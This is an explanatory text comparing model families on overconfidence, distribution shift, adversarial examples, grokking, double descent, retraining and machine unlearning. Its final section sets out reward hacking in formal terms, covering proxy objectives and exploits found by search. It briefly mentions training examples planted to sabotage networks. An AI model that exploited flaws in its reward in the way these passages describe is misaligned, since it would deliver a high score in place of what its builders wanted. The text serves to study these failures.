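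The ReLUs divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If we keep scaling an input up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the scores change at constant rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 99.3% when the gap reaches 5, and 99.995% ten units later. The proof assumes only that no two classes' scores have the same slopes in such a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

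The same reasoning applies to logistic regression, which has one linear score everywhere. A decision tree's confidence is constant beyond its last threshold, but it can be 100%, as in a fully grown tree whose leaves each contain a single class. Some kernel models are uncertain far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, which add up an input's similarities to the training examples. When an input is far from all the examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the class scores are too, and with ten classes each gets a confidence of about 10%.

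Overconfidence far from the data thus comes from the form of the model, and both linear models and neural networks have it. The theorem is less worrying for photographs, because pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on random noise, which made them less confident on unrelated images too, with similar test error on the original task. The theorem still applies to these networks.

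Higher accuracy doesn't reliably make a model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs or at giving right answers a high probability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how well 56 image classifiers distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. More accurate models tended to be better at this up to 76% accuracy, the level of a standard ResNet-50. Above that level, they were very slightly worse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's perplexity during training. Perplexity is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. On familiar data, perplexity fell as the model's answers improved. On unfamiliar data, the saved version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. The study attributes such mismatches to rising confidence.

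### Many families on one line

Most shifts are milder than doubling the range of x. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how much accuracy models lose under these milder shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines, random forests and many kinds of deep network. They then plotted each model's accuracy on data from a shifted source against its accuracy on held-back data like its training data.

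In the clearest case, researchers tested 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on CIFAR-10.2, a new set made in much the same way. The models did worse on the new photographs, but a straight line relating their accuracy on the two sets fitted the results with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be perfect. The older methods fell on the same line as the deep networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training examples moved it along the line but not away from it.

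Miller and colleagues found almost equally good fits for photographs with artificial fog (0.990) and satellite images from later years (0.984). They fitted the line after replacing each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction a of the area to its left. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

A simple model suggests why such a line might appear. Suppose the inputs from two classes form two round clouds, and a linear classifier separates them. Its accuracy depends on the distance between the centres of the clouds, measured in the direction the classifier uses, relative to their width. If a shift multiplies that distance by α and the width by γ, then for every linear classifier

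Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 80% falls to 72%. The shift may also move the centres in another direction. If that direction is random and there are thousands of features, it will be almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the movement will hardly affect accuracy. In simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

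On shifts like these, an older method would do better on the new data only if it were also more accurate on familiar data, and on photographs older methods are usually much less accurate. However, the line describes average accuracy, so two models at the same point could still fail on different photographs. R² is also high partly because the models range from poor to excellent. Models of almost equal accuracy, such as D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, can still differ under a shift.

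### Where the line breaks

The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients. The task is to detect whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the second test uses images from a new hospital, which stains and scans its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. These differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Artificially varying the training images reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

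The tests on Camelyon17 included random-feature models, which are not deep networks. These models apply many random transformations to each image and fit a linear model to the results. Their accuracy at the new hospital was also hard to predict.

Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added equal, independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs. This fits the simple model, in which a shift widens the clouds by the same proportion in every direction. Equal noise has the most effect where photographs normally vary little, so it does more harm to models that rely on those small variations.

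### Tables of records

Bank and hospital records need a separate test, since boosted trees often match or beat neural networks on them. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The methods include three kinds of boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and techniques designed to withstand differences between training and test data. Each model was trained on data from some groups, such as certain schools or regions, and tested on others.

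The best boosted trees lost 34 percentage points of accuracy when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. They lost 23 points on home-equity loans when the borrowers' estimated risk level changed, but only about 1 point when predicting incomes in a new region. No neural network consistently did better than boosted trees. Techniques meant to help models handle new data sometimes narrowed the gap between familiar and new data, but mostly by making models less accurate on the familiar data.

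Accuracy on familiar and new groups again rose together, with a correlation of 0.81. This is weaker evidence for a common line than the CIFAR-10 result, because it mixes 15 tasks, and an easy task may be easy in both groups. Gardner and colleagues could explain about 99% of the variation in accuracy on new groups by combining accuracy on familiar groups with the change in how often the right answer was yes. They selected only tasks where well-tuned baselines had a clear gap between familiar and new groups, so the benchmark can't show how common such gaps are.

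A change in the share of yes answers can make accuracy misleading. If 95% of the people in a new group repay their loans, a model that approves everyone is 95% accurate. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) tests the line on models trained with tabular data. It therefore plots F1 scores as well as accuracy, because they account for how well a model does on each class.

Even a perfect line has limited practical use, because drawing it requires testing several models on labelled examples from the new setting. Other methods try to estimate a model's new accuracy from its outputs. *ALSA* (2025) compares several of them on images, text and networks of linked documents. Each existing method was wrong by more than 10% on at least one dataset. The paper's new method stayed below 10% on all of them, but according to the paper, no method can be right under all conditions.

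### Training on other data first

Developers often pretrain neural networks on a large general dataset before training them on the task itself. Pretraining could make a network more robust by showing it a wider variety of inputs. Miller and colleagues found that it always improved accuracy on both familiar and new data, but only sometimes changed the relation between the two accuracies.

Networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved up the same line as the others on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but formed a different line on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with a new camera angle but not with satellite images, since those are all taken from above.

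Networks trained on ImageNet and tested on the CIFAR-10 photographs with no further training still lost some accuracy between the old and new test sets, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the ImageNet networks, the old test photographs were no closer to the training data than the new ones, so part of the original drop probably came from training on CIFAR-10. The remaining drop suggests that the new photographs are harder for current methods, though people do about equally well on both sets.

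### The geometry of adversarial examples

The simple model of two clouds assumes that the direction of a shift does not depend on the classifier. An adversary can choose the direction after studying the classifier, and then the line no longer holds. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong.

Every classifier divides the space of inputs into regions and assigns one class to each. An input close to the border of its region is easy to turn into an adversarial example, and each family of models places these borders differently.

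In a linear model, many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.001, but changing every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that pushes the score toward the decision boundary, moves it by 0.784. Small changes to all the pixels can therefore change the predicted class even when the same change to one pixel would not. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so small changes can add up there too.

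A decision tree's output can change at its thresholds. If a tree splits off incomes above $60,000, an applicant who earns $60,001 can move to another leaf by losing a dollar, and a hand-written rule with the same threshold would be just as sensitive. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the boundary runs halfway between neighbouring examples of different classes, so two such examples that are 0.2 apart are each only 0.1 from it.

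Small changes to an input can fool tree ensembles, even though trees have no smooth slope for an attacker to follow. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked boosted ensembles of 200 trees of depth 8, the same size as the loan ensemble described earlier. The ensemble trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classified 98% of test digits correctly. The average attack on it succeeded without changing any pixel by more than 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes looked like faint noise to the human eye.

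### Attacks that work on several families

An alteration that fools one model often fools others, including models from different families. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST digits. They altered digits to fool one model, then tested the other models on the same altered digits.

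The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the digits altered to fool the logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87%. Across attacks on the different models, the tree's error rate ranged from 47% to 89%, while the neural network's ranged from 1% to 38%. A vote among all five models misclassified 44% of the digits altered for the logistic regression. In this experiment, the neural network was the hardest to fool with inputs made for another model.

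Models that solve the same problem often rely on similar patterns. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two logistic regressions trained on different samples of 3s and 7s. They learned similar weights, so similar alterations fool both. In the 2016 experiment, alterations made to fool one logistic regression also fooled another trained on a separate set of digits more than 94% of the time. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%.

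The experiment is not a fair ranking of the families. The alterations made for the tree were about a tenth as large as those made for most of the others, and all the models were small by today's standards. The attacks on trees and nearest neighbours were also weaker than later ones, which made these models seem tougher than they were. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that finds the smallest successful alteration for single trees and for one-nearest-neighbour classifiers. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, the alterations it found for trees were about half as large as those found by an earlier method of Papernot and colleagues, and those for nearest neighbours were about a quarter as large.

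### Defences for different families

The best-known defence for neural networks is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered examples labelled with their correct answers. Chen and colleagues report that it worked against various attacks, whereas stronger attacks had defeated many other defences by 2019.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to boosted trees. An earlier attempt by Kantchelian and colleagues made an ensemble more robust to changes in a few features but less robust to small changes in many. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because boosting leaves each tree unchanged once it has been added, so the first trees never train on altered examples that appear later. In a neural network, every weight can keep changing during training.

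Their own defence changes how the program chooses each question. Normally it scores a question by how well it separates the training examples, even if many lie close to the threshold. In one illustration, a question classifies eight of ten points correctly, but small alterations could make it wrong about all ten. Another question gets seven right whatever small alterations an attacker makes. The new program chooses the second question because it estimates each question's score after the most harmful alterations.

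On MNIST, this raised the average alteration needed to fool the 200 trees from 0.072 to 0.373, and accuracy stayed at 98%. The results were weaker on other data. On one genetic dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88%, while the alteration needed grew only from 0.053 to 0.062. On a large physics dataset, accuracy fell from 76% to 71%.

Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training made nearest-neighbour classifiers easier to fool on eight of nine datasets. To see how this can happen, suppose there is a red training point at 0 and a blue one at 1, so each is 0.5 from the border. Adversarial training adds a copy of each point, moved just far enough to cross the border but keeping its original colour. This puts a red point at 0.51 and a blue one at 0.49, so the nearest border to each original point is now only 0.245 away.

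A better defence for nearest neighbours is to delete some of the training data. Yang and colleagues remove as few points as possible so that the remaining points of different classes are at least a chosen distance apart. With one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, inputs then had to be altered 1.2 to 4.7 times as much to change the prediction. The method also helped single trees and random forests on all nine datasets. Choosing the distance involves a compromise, because a larger one can reduce accuracy.

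These factors compare each defended model with its own undefended version, so they don't show which family is safest. Some researchers have tried to combine the strengths of two families by applying nearest neighbours to the values of a network's hidden neurons. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, tested three such designs. The designs looked robust under weak attacks, but under a stronger attack none appeared more robust than an ordinary network with adversarial training.

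Neural networks too lose accuracy on ordinary images when they are adversarially trained, according to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a 2026 comparison of 56 image classifiers. Among the models below 76% accuracy, most were adversarially trained, and the less accurate ones also tended to be worse at recognising that an image was unfamiliar.

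## Predicting and correcting what training produces

Developers rarely train a model only once. They train it for longer, add features, and add or delete records, and each change can produce a different model. Their control depends on whether they can predict how the new model will behave and whether they can fix a fault without causing others.

### Grokking in a kernel machine

The standard demonstration of grokking, the late and sudden success on new cases, uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 61, the numbers run from 0 to 60 and then start again, so 40 + 30 = 9. The model trains on a random part of the 61² = 3,721 possible additions and is tested on the rest.

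In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) produced grokking in a kernel machine, without a neural network or gradient descent. They represent each addition by 122 inputs. The first 61 are all 0 except for a single 1 that marks the first number, and the other 61 mark the second number in the same way. The model outputs 61 scores, one for each possible answer.

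An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity. This algorithm, the recursive feature machine, improves the measure in rounds:

1. Fit a kernel machine exactly. One of the similarity functions is k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)², where M is a table of 122 by 122 numbers that at first treats all inputs alike. Solving a set of linear equations gives weights αᵢ that reproduce every training answer without error.
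2. Compute the average gradient outer product. For each training example, find how much each output would change if each input rose slightly. These slopes form a matrix J, and averaging over the n examples gives G = (1/n) Σ JJᵀ. The entries of G are large for inputs, and pairs of inputs, that strongly affect the outputs.
3. Replace M with the square root of G. This has the same effect as transforming every input x into M^½x, which stretches the directions that mattered and shrinks the others.
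4. Return to step 1.

Suppose a model with two inputs has learned f(x) = 3x₁. Its slope is 3 in x₁ and 0 in x₂ everywhere, so G has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the square root of G has a 3 in that corner. In the next round, k(x, x′) = (3x₁x₁′)², so x₂ no longer affects how similar two examples are.

Mallinar and colleagues ran 30 rounds each for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The training loss was zero in every round, because step 1 always fits the examples exactly. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then jumped to 100%.

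The choice of metric doesn't explain this jump. Other researchers had suggested that such jumps may be a mirage, because accuracy doesn't reflect whether a wrong answer is getting closer to being right. Test loss does reflect this, and it also stayed flat during the early rounds, even for the correct answer's score alone. The suggestion better fits another experiment in the same paper, which varied the amount of training data. Accuracy rose sharply at about 25% of the possible examples, but test loss improved gradually.

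### Hidden progress before the jump

The matrix M changed steadily during the flat rounds. For addition and subtraction, it ended up with blocks in a striped pattern called circulant, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, as in (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a).

Mallinar and colleagues tracked this with two measures. Circulant deviation measures how much the entries along each stripe differ from one another, and is zero when the pattern is perfect. Alignment measures how similar the current matrix is to the final one. Both improved gradually from early on, while the training and test losses showed no sign of progress.

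The stripes seem to make the arithmetic learnable. An ordinary kernel machine solved the new cases without any rounds of adjustment when its inputs were first transformed by a random matrix with these stripes.

So the jump had a gradual cause, and it was unpredictable partly because nobody knew what to measure. However, someone training the first such model could not have used either measure to predict the jump. Alignment requires the finished matrix, and circulant deviation requires knowing to look for stripes. For multiplication, the stripes appear only after someone reorders the numbers as powers of 2. Modulo 61, for example, the product of 8 = 2³ and 16 = 2⁴ is 6 = 2⁷, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Someone who has studied one finished model could use the stripes to follow the next run on modular arithmetic, but the stripes would be little help with an unfamiliar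 task.

The first round is an ordinary kernel machine, and it fails on new cases. Performance on new cases jumped in later rounds, as the algorithm kept building its own features, which neural networks also do. Neural networks that the researchers trained on the same four operations developed the same stripes. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour method or a linear regression solved by formula has no later rounds in which its performance could jump.

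A linear model trained in small steps can change its predictions long after it has fitted the training data. In the earlier example with two equal features, the weights (3, −2) fit the training data perfectly and predict 4 for the input (2, 1). A slight penalty on large weights then moves them slowly towards (½, ½), which predicts 1.5, while the training error stays close to zero. If outputs above 2 count as "yes", the model's classification of this input eventually changes from yes to no.

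Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, but they had to choose the conditions carefully. They used two training points, three irrelevant features, and starting weights close to zero for the useful feature and 0.9 for the others. Accuracy on new cases lagged behind training accuracy from about the 20th pass through the data to the 1,000th, and didn't always reach 100% afterwards. They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, with ordinary starting values. In both kinds of model, grokking disappeared without a penalty on complexity. Mallinar and colleagues' algorithm shows grokking with no explicit penalty, so such a penalty can't be necessary for every kind of grokking.

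### Double descent

Builders also need to know what will happen if they make a model larger. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern they named double descent. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise, which happens once the model has enough parameters to fit accidents in the training data.

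Their clearest case is a random-feature model like those in the Camelyon17 tests. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of random features. Error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training image and was useless for classifying new ones. With more features, it improved again and eventually outperformed the best smaller model. Someone who stopped at 10,000 features would have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger models.

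Extra features can help by allowing smaller weights to fit the data. Suppose one training example has features (1, 1) and answer 1, and another has features (1, 1.1) and answer 1.2, where the extra 0.2 is noise. The only weights that fit both are −1 and 2, so a little noise has produced large weights that will distort other predictions. Now add a feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. Many sets of weights fit, and the one with the smallest sum of squares is about (0.49, 0.51, 0.15), which reduces that sum from 5 to about 0.5. Belkin and colleagues' linear models also used the smallest weights that fitted the data.

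Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for neural networks with one hidden layer, random forests and boosting. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reply in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the curves outside deep learning come from joining two different ways of adding parameters. In the forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it could have no more, then began averaging several full-grown trees. Adding leaves while the number of trees is fixed gives an ordinary curve with at most one dip, and adding trees while the number of leaves is fixed either lowers the error or keeps it level. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

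In the linear case, the switch happens automatically once there are more features than training examples. The model still fits only as many independent quantities as there are examples, and adding features just improves what it builds those quantities from.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw count of parameters with an effective one. All of these methods predict a weighted sum of the training answers, so they define

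effective parameters = n × average of (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where sᵢ is the weight on training answer i and the average runs over the new inputs. A nearest-neighbour method that averages 5 of 10,000 examples gives each of them a weight of 1/5, so the squares add up to 1/5 and the effective number is 2,000. Adding trees to a forest spreads the weight over more examples and lowers this number. When they plotted error against effective parameters, the second descent folded back into the textbook curve.

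In their reply, Curth and colleagues don't dispute the measurements, so counting parameters remains a poor way to forecast error, even for linear models and forests. They offer a better measure for these methods, but deliberately left deep networks out of their study.

### Unstable and stable training

Retraining can also change a model when its size stays the same and its data hardly change. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make a large change in the model. The unstable procedures he lists are decision trees, neural networks and choosing a subset of features for a linear regression. The stable ones are nearest neighbours and ridge regression, which limits the size of a linear model's weights.

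Suppose a program builds a decision tree from 100 loan records and scores each question by how many records it classifies correctly. A question about income classifies 81 correctly and one about missed payments classifies 80, so the income question goes at the top of the tree. If the bank deletes two records that only the income question classified correctly and reruns the program, the income question scores 79 and the missed-payments question still scores 80. The missed-payments question now goes at the top, and the program grows every branch below it from different groups of records.

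Linear models can be stable or unstable depending on how people fit them. When the features are uncorrelated, choosing the best subset means keeping every weight above some cutoff and setting the rest to zero. If the cutoff is 1 and a small change in the data moves a weight from 1.01 to 0.99, the fitted weight drops from 1.01 to 0. Ridge regression divides all the weights by the same number. If that number is 2, the same change moves the fitted weight only from 0.505 to 0.495. Breiman shows that instability also makes it harder to choose the best model, because the error estimates are noisier.

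In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) tested his remedy of averaging on trees grown from random samples of the training records. On simulated data where no method could get below 14% error, single trees misclassified 29.1% of new cases and votes of 50 trees misclassified 19.3%. Across all his classification datasets, voting cut the error by 6% to 77%.

For numerical predictions, he proves that the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual models. If the right answer is 10 and two trees predict 12 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, an average of 10. The average prediction, 13, has a squared error of 9. Averaging reduces the error more when the trees disagree more. Stable methods gain little and can get slightly worse.

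### Changing one input

Engineers usually keep software manageable by dividing it into parts that they can change separately. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning undermines this, because a model mixes all its inputs together. If an engineer adds a feature, removes one or changes how its values vary, retraining may change the weight on every other feature. The paper summarizes this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to training settings and the choice of data as well.

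The linear vaccination model is a small example, because adding age to it reversed the sign of another weight. But the slogan is not always literally true. In a linear regression with uncorrelated features, removing one feature leaves the other weights unchanged. Sculley and colleagues worked at Google and drew on experience with live systems. They didn't measure how often such changes do harm or compare types of model.

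Their account also explains how improving one model can make a whole system worse. Suppose one model underestimates the risk of self-employed borrowers by 5 points, and another team trains a second model that adds the 5 points back. If someone later fixes the first model, the combined estimate will be 5 points too high. The same can happen when any model in a longer chain of corrections is improved.

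The same can happen in an ensemble. Imagine three models that vote on six cases. Model A is wrong about cases 1 and 2, B about 3 and 4, and C about 5 and 6, so the majority is always right. A better version of A is wrong only about case 3. It makes half as many errors, but now A and B outvote C on case 3, so the ensemble gets that case wrong.

Sculley and colleagues add that a model in use can shape its own future training data. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a model that wrongly rejects a group may never receive the repayment records that would correct it. This can happen with any method that learns from the results of its own decisions.

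Hand-written software has hidden connections too. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. But they note that standard tools can trace which parts of a program depend on which others, while tools for tracing data dependencies are far less common.

### Deleting one training example

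Correcting a model sometimes means removing the influence of particular examples, perhaps because they were wrong or because a person has a legal right to have their data erased. Researchers call this machine unlearning. Retraining without those examples always works, but it can be too slow or expensive to repeat for every request.

Suppose we fit y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 9). The weight with the smallest squared error is

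w = (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·9) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 32/14 ≈ 2.29.

Without the last point, w = 5/5 = 1, so one bad record more than doubled the weight. Its effect remains in the weight even though the model no longer contains the record. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) contrasts linear models, which keep only the fitted weights, with kernel methods, which store the whole training set.

| Family | How to remove one example's influence exactly |
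|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Delete the stored row |
| Bayesian network with fixed arrows | Subtract the example from the counts behind the tables |
| Linear regression | Apply a formula to the weights |
| Support vector machine | Do nothing if the example's weight αᵢ is zero, otherwise recalculate the weights |
| Random forest | Update stored counts and regrow any branch whose question changes |
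| Neural network | Retrain, or retrain the affected part of an ensemble |

For linear regression, let A be the sum of xxᵀ over all training examples, where x is the list of an example's features. Deleting an example changes A to A − xxᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + (A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹) / (1 − xᵀA⁻¹x).

If y is the deleted example's answer, the new weights are

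w_new = w − A⁻¹x(y − xᵀw) / (1 − xᵀA⁻¹x).

In the example, A = 14 and x = 3. The old model's error on the third point was 9 − 96/14 = 30/14. The correction is (3/14)(30/14) / (1 − 9/14) = 18/14, which gives the correct weight, 32/14 − 18/14 = 1. With 100 features, the correction takes tens of thousands of multiplications, whereas refitting from a million records takes about 10 billion. The formula fails if the denominator is zero, which happens when the deleted example was the only one that determined some combination of the weights. The remaining data then leave the weights undetermined, as happened when x₁ and x₂ were always equal.

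Deleting a training example from a random forest takes more preparation. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) describes a method that stores counts at each question in a tree, for the question in use and for a random selection of alternatives. It also stores a list of the training examples at each leaf. To delete an example, the program follows its path down the tree, updates the counts and checks whether another question now scores better. If one does, the program regrows only the branch below that point. The method chooses the questions near the top at random, since replacing those would take the most computation. Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion is exact, meaning that each possible forest is as likely as it would be after retraining from scratch.

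On a physics dataset of 11 million examples, retraining took 1.3 hours. In that time their method deleted more than 17,000 examples one after another, with about half a percentage point more error. Without the random questions at the top, deletion was typically about 250 times as fast as retraining across 14 datasets, but only about 50 times as fast when they repeatedly picked the most disruptive of 1,000 candidates. The models took up 10 to 113 times as much memory as ordinary forests. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *DynFrs* that a later method for forests deletes examples orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones and predicts better.

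No such shortcut exists for an ordinary deep network. Gradient descent takes a long series of steps, each starting from the weights the previous one left, so an example that altered an early step affected every later one. One exact method trains several networks on separate parts of the data, so deleting an example affects only one of them. Brophy and Lowd object that this takes a lot of storage and makes predictions significantly worse.

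Approximate unlearning accepts a model that is close to the retrained one. A common definition requires that, for any set of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearning gives a model in the set) / P(retraining gives a model in the set) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of about 1.1, and with ε = 0, unlearning is exact. Some methods apply the mathematics of linear models to a network's last layer. This is fast, but if the deleted example also helped train the earlier layers, its influence on them remains. Other methods adjust the whole network without retraining it, but Brophy and Lowd described these methods as requiring a lot of computation.

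### Removing a behaviour

Deleting a training example may not remove the behaviour it contributed to. Suppose the training data for the line also include the point (3, 8.9). The fitted weight is then 58.7/23 ≈ 2.55. Deleting (3, 9) exactly lowers it only to 31.7/14 ≈ 2.26, because the similar point still raises it. Exact deletion is enough if a customer has asked the bank to erase her record, but not if an engineer wanted the weight near 1.

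Most unwanted behaviours don't come from a single training example. Deleting one horse photograph with a copyright tag would hardly have changed that classifier, and the asthma rule came from the accurate records of many patients. Fast deletion can still help with diagnosis. Brophy and Lowd suggest deleting each training example in turn and seeing how a prediction changes, to find which examples influenced it most.

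People can edit a behaviour more precisely when different inputs share less of the model. In a single decision tree, a bank can change the output of one leaf and affect only the applicants who reach it. With one-nearest-neighbour prediction, adding a corrected example affects only the inputs that are closer to it than to any other example. Changing a feature's weight in a linear model affects every applicant with a non-zero value for that feature, but the effect on each is easy to calculate.

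In an ensemble of 200 trees, the applicants whom the bank wants to treat differently reach up to 200 leaves and share each one with a different group of other people. A neural network's weights are shared even more widely, and further training on corrected examples can change unrelated behaviour. Brophy and Lowd discuss methods that correct examples planted to sabotage a network, then retrain the network on the corrected versions. The results were promising, but the methods gave no guarantee of how much of the planted examples' influence they had removed.

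## How optimisation finds solutions nobody intended

Retraining corrects a model only if the training score rewards the right thing. Builders often can't measure what they want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for it. A bank that wants borrowers who will repay a 25-year mortgage might train on whether past borrowers kept up their payments for two years, because it can't wait 25 years for the data. The two measures give the same result for most people, but a program that searches hard for the highest score can find one that comes from a flaw in the proxy rather than from what the builders wanted. This can happen with any objective that people write down, and it doesn't require a network to acquire goals of its own.

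### Selecting the highest score

Suppose each candidate solution has a true value V, but we see only a score, S = V + U, where U is an independent error. Both V and U follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest score among 10 candidates averages about 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2. For 1,000 candidates, it averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

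The true value V and the error U have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The best of 10 candidates therefore has an expected true value of 1.1 and an expected error of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, both figures are 2.3. The longer search finds a better candidate but roughly doubles the gap between score and true value. A noisier measure makes this worse. If U had a standard deviation of 2, true value would make up on average only a fifth of the winning score.

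This calculation is the same whether the candidates are linear models, decision trees, hand-written rules or neural networks, as long as someone picks the one with the highest score.

Searching more always helps in this example, even though the score becomes more misleading. But searching more can do harm if a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit, meaning it scores highly because of a flaw in the measure. These candidates all score 10, which is higher than practically all the others, but their true values average 0.

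| Candidates | Best score without exploits | Its expected true value | Expected true value of the winner if exploits are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search through 100 candidates finds an exploit about 10% of the time, and a search through 10,000 almost always does. Someone who tested the method on 100 candidates would probably conclude that the score was a good measure.

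### When a proxy is safe

How good does a proxy have to be for optimising it never to do harm? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer this for reinforcement learning, in which a system acts step by step and collects numerical rewards. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies for which

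J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. Under this proxy reward, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2. The pair of rewards is hackable because the proxy reverses the owner's ranking. If the owner also rewards cleaning the bedroom, the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. At worst, it gives two sets the same score when the owner values them differently, or different scores when the owner values them equally.

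But this safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The first policy scores 0.6 on both measures. The second scores 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner, so the two measures now rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can nearly always be hacked. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, which means some policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. So a safe proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward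 does or be useless for choosing between them.

The proof relies on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in the policy raises one and lowers the other, and an open set contains every small change. Considering only policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy doesn't help, because they also contain an open set.

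For a finite list of policies, however, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this result without the condition about visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected it by adding that condition. Even when such a proxy exists, a builder who can't write down the true reward has no obvious way to find it.

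The theorem applies whether the policy is a table, a tree or a neural network, although the form can matter indirectly by limiting which policies are possible. For example, a thermostat with ten fixed settings has only ten policies, so it falls under the finite case.

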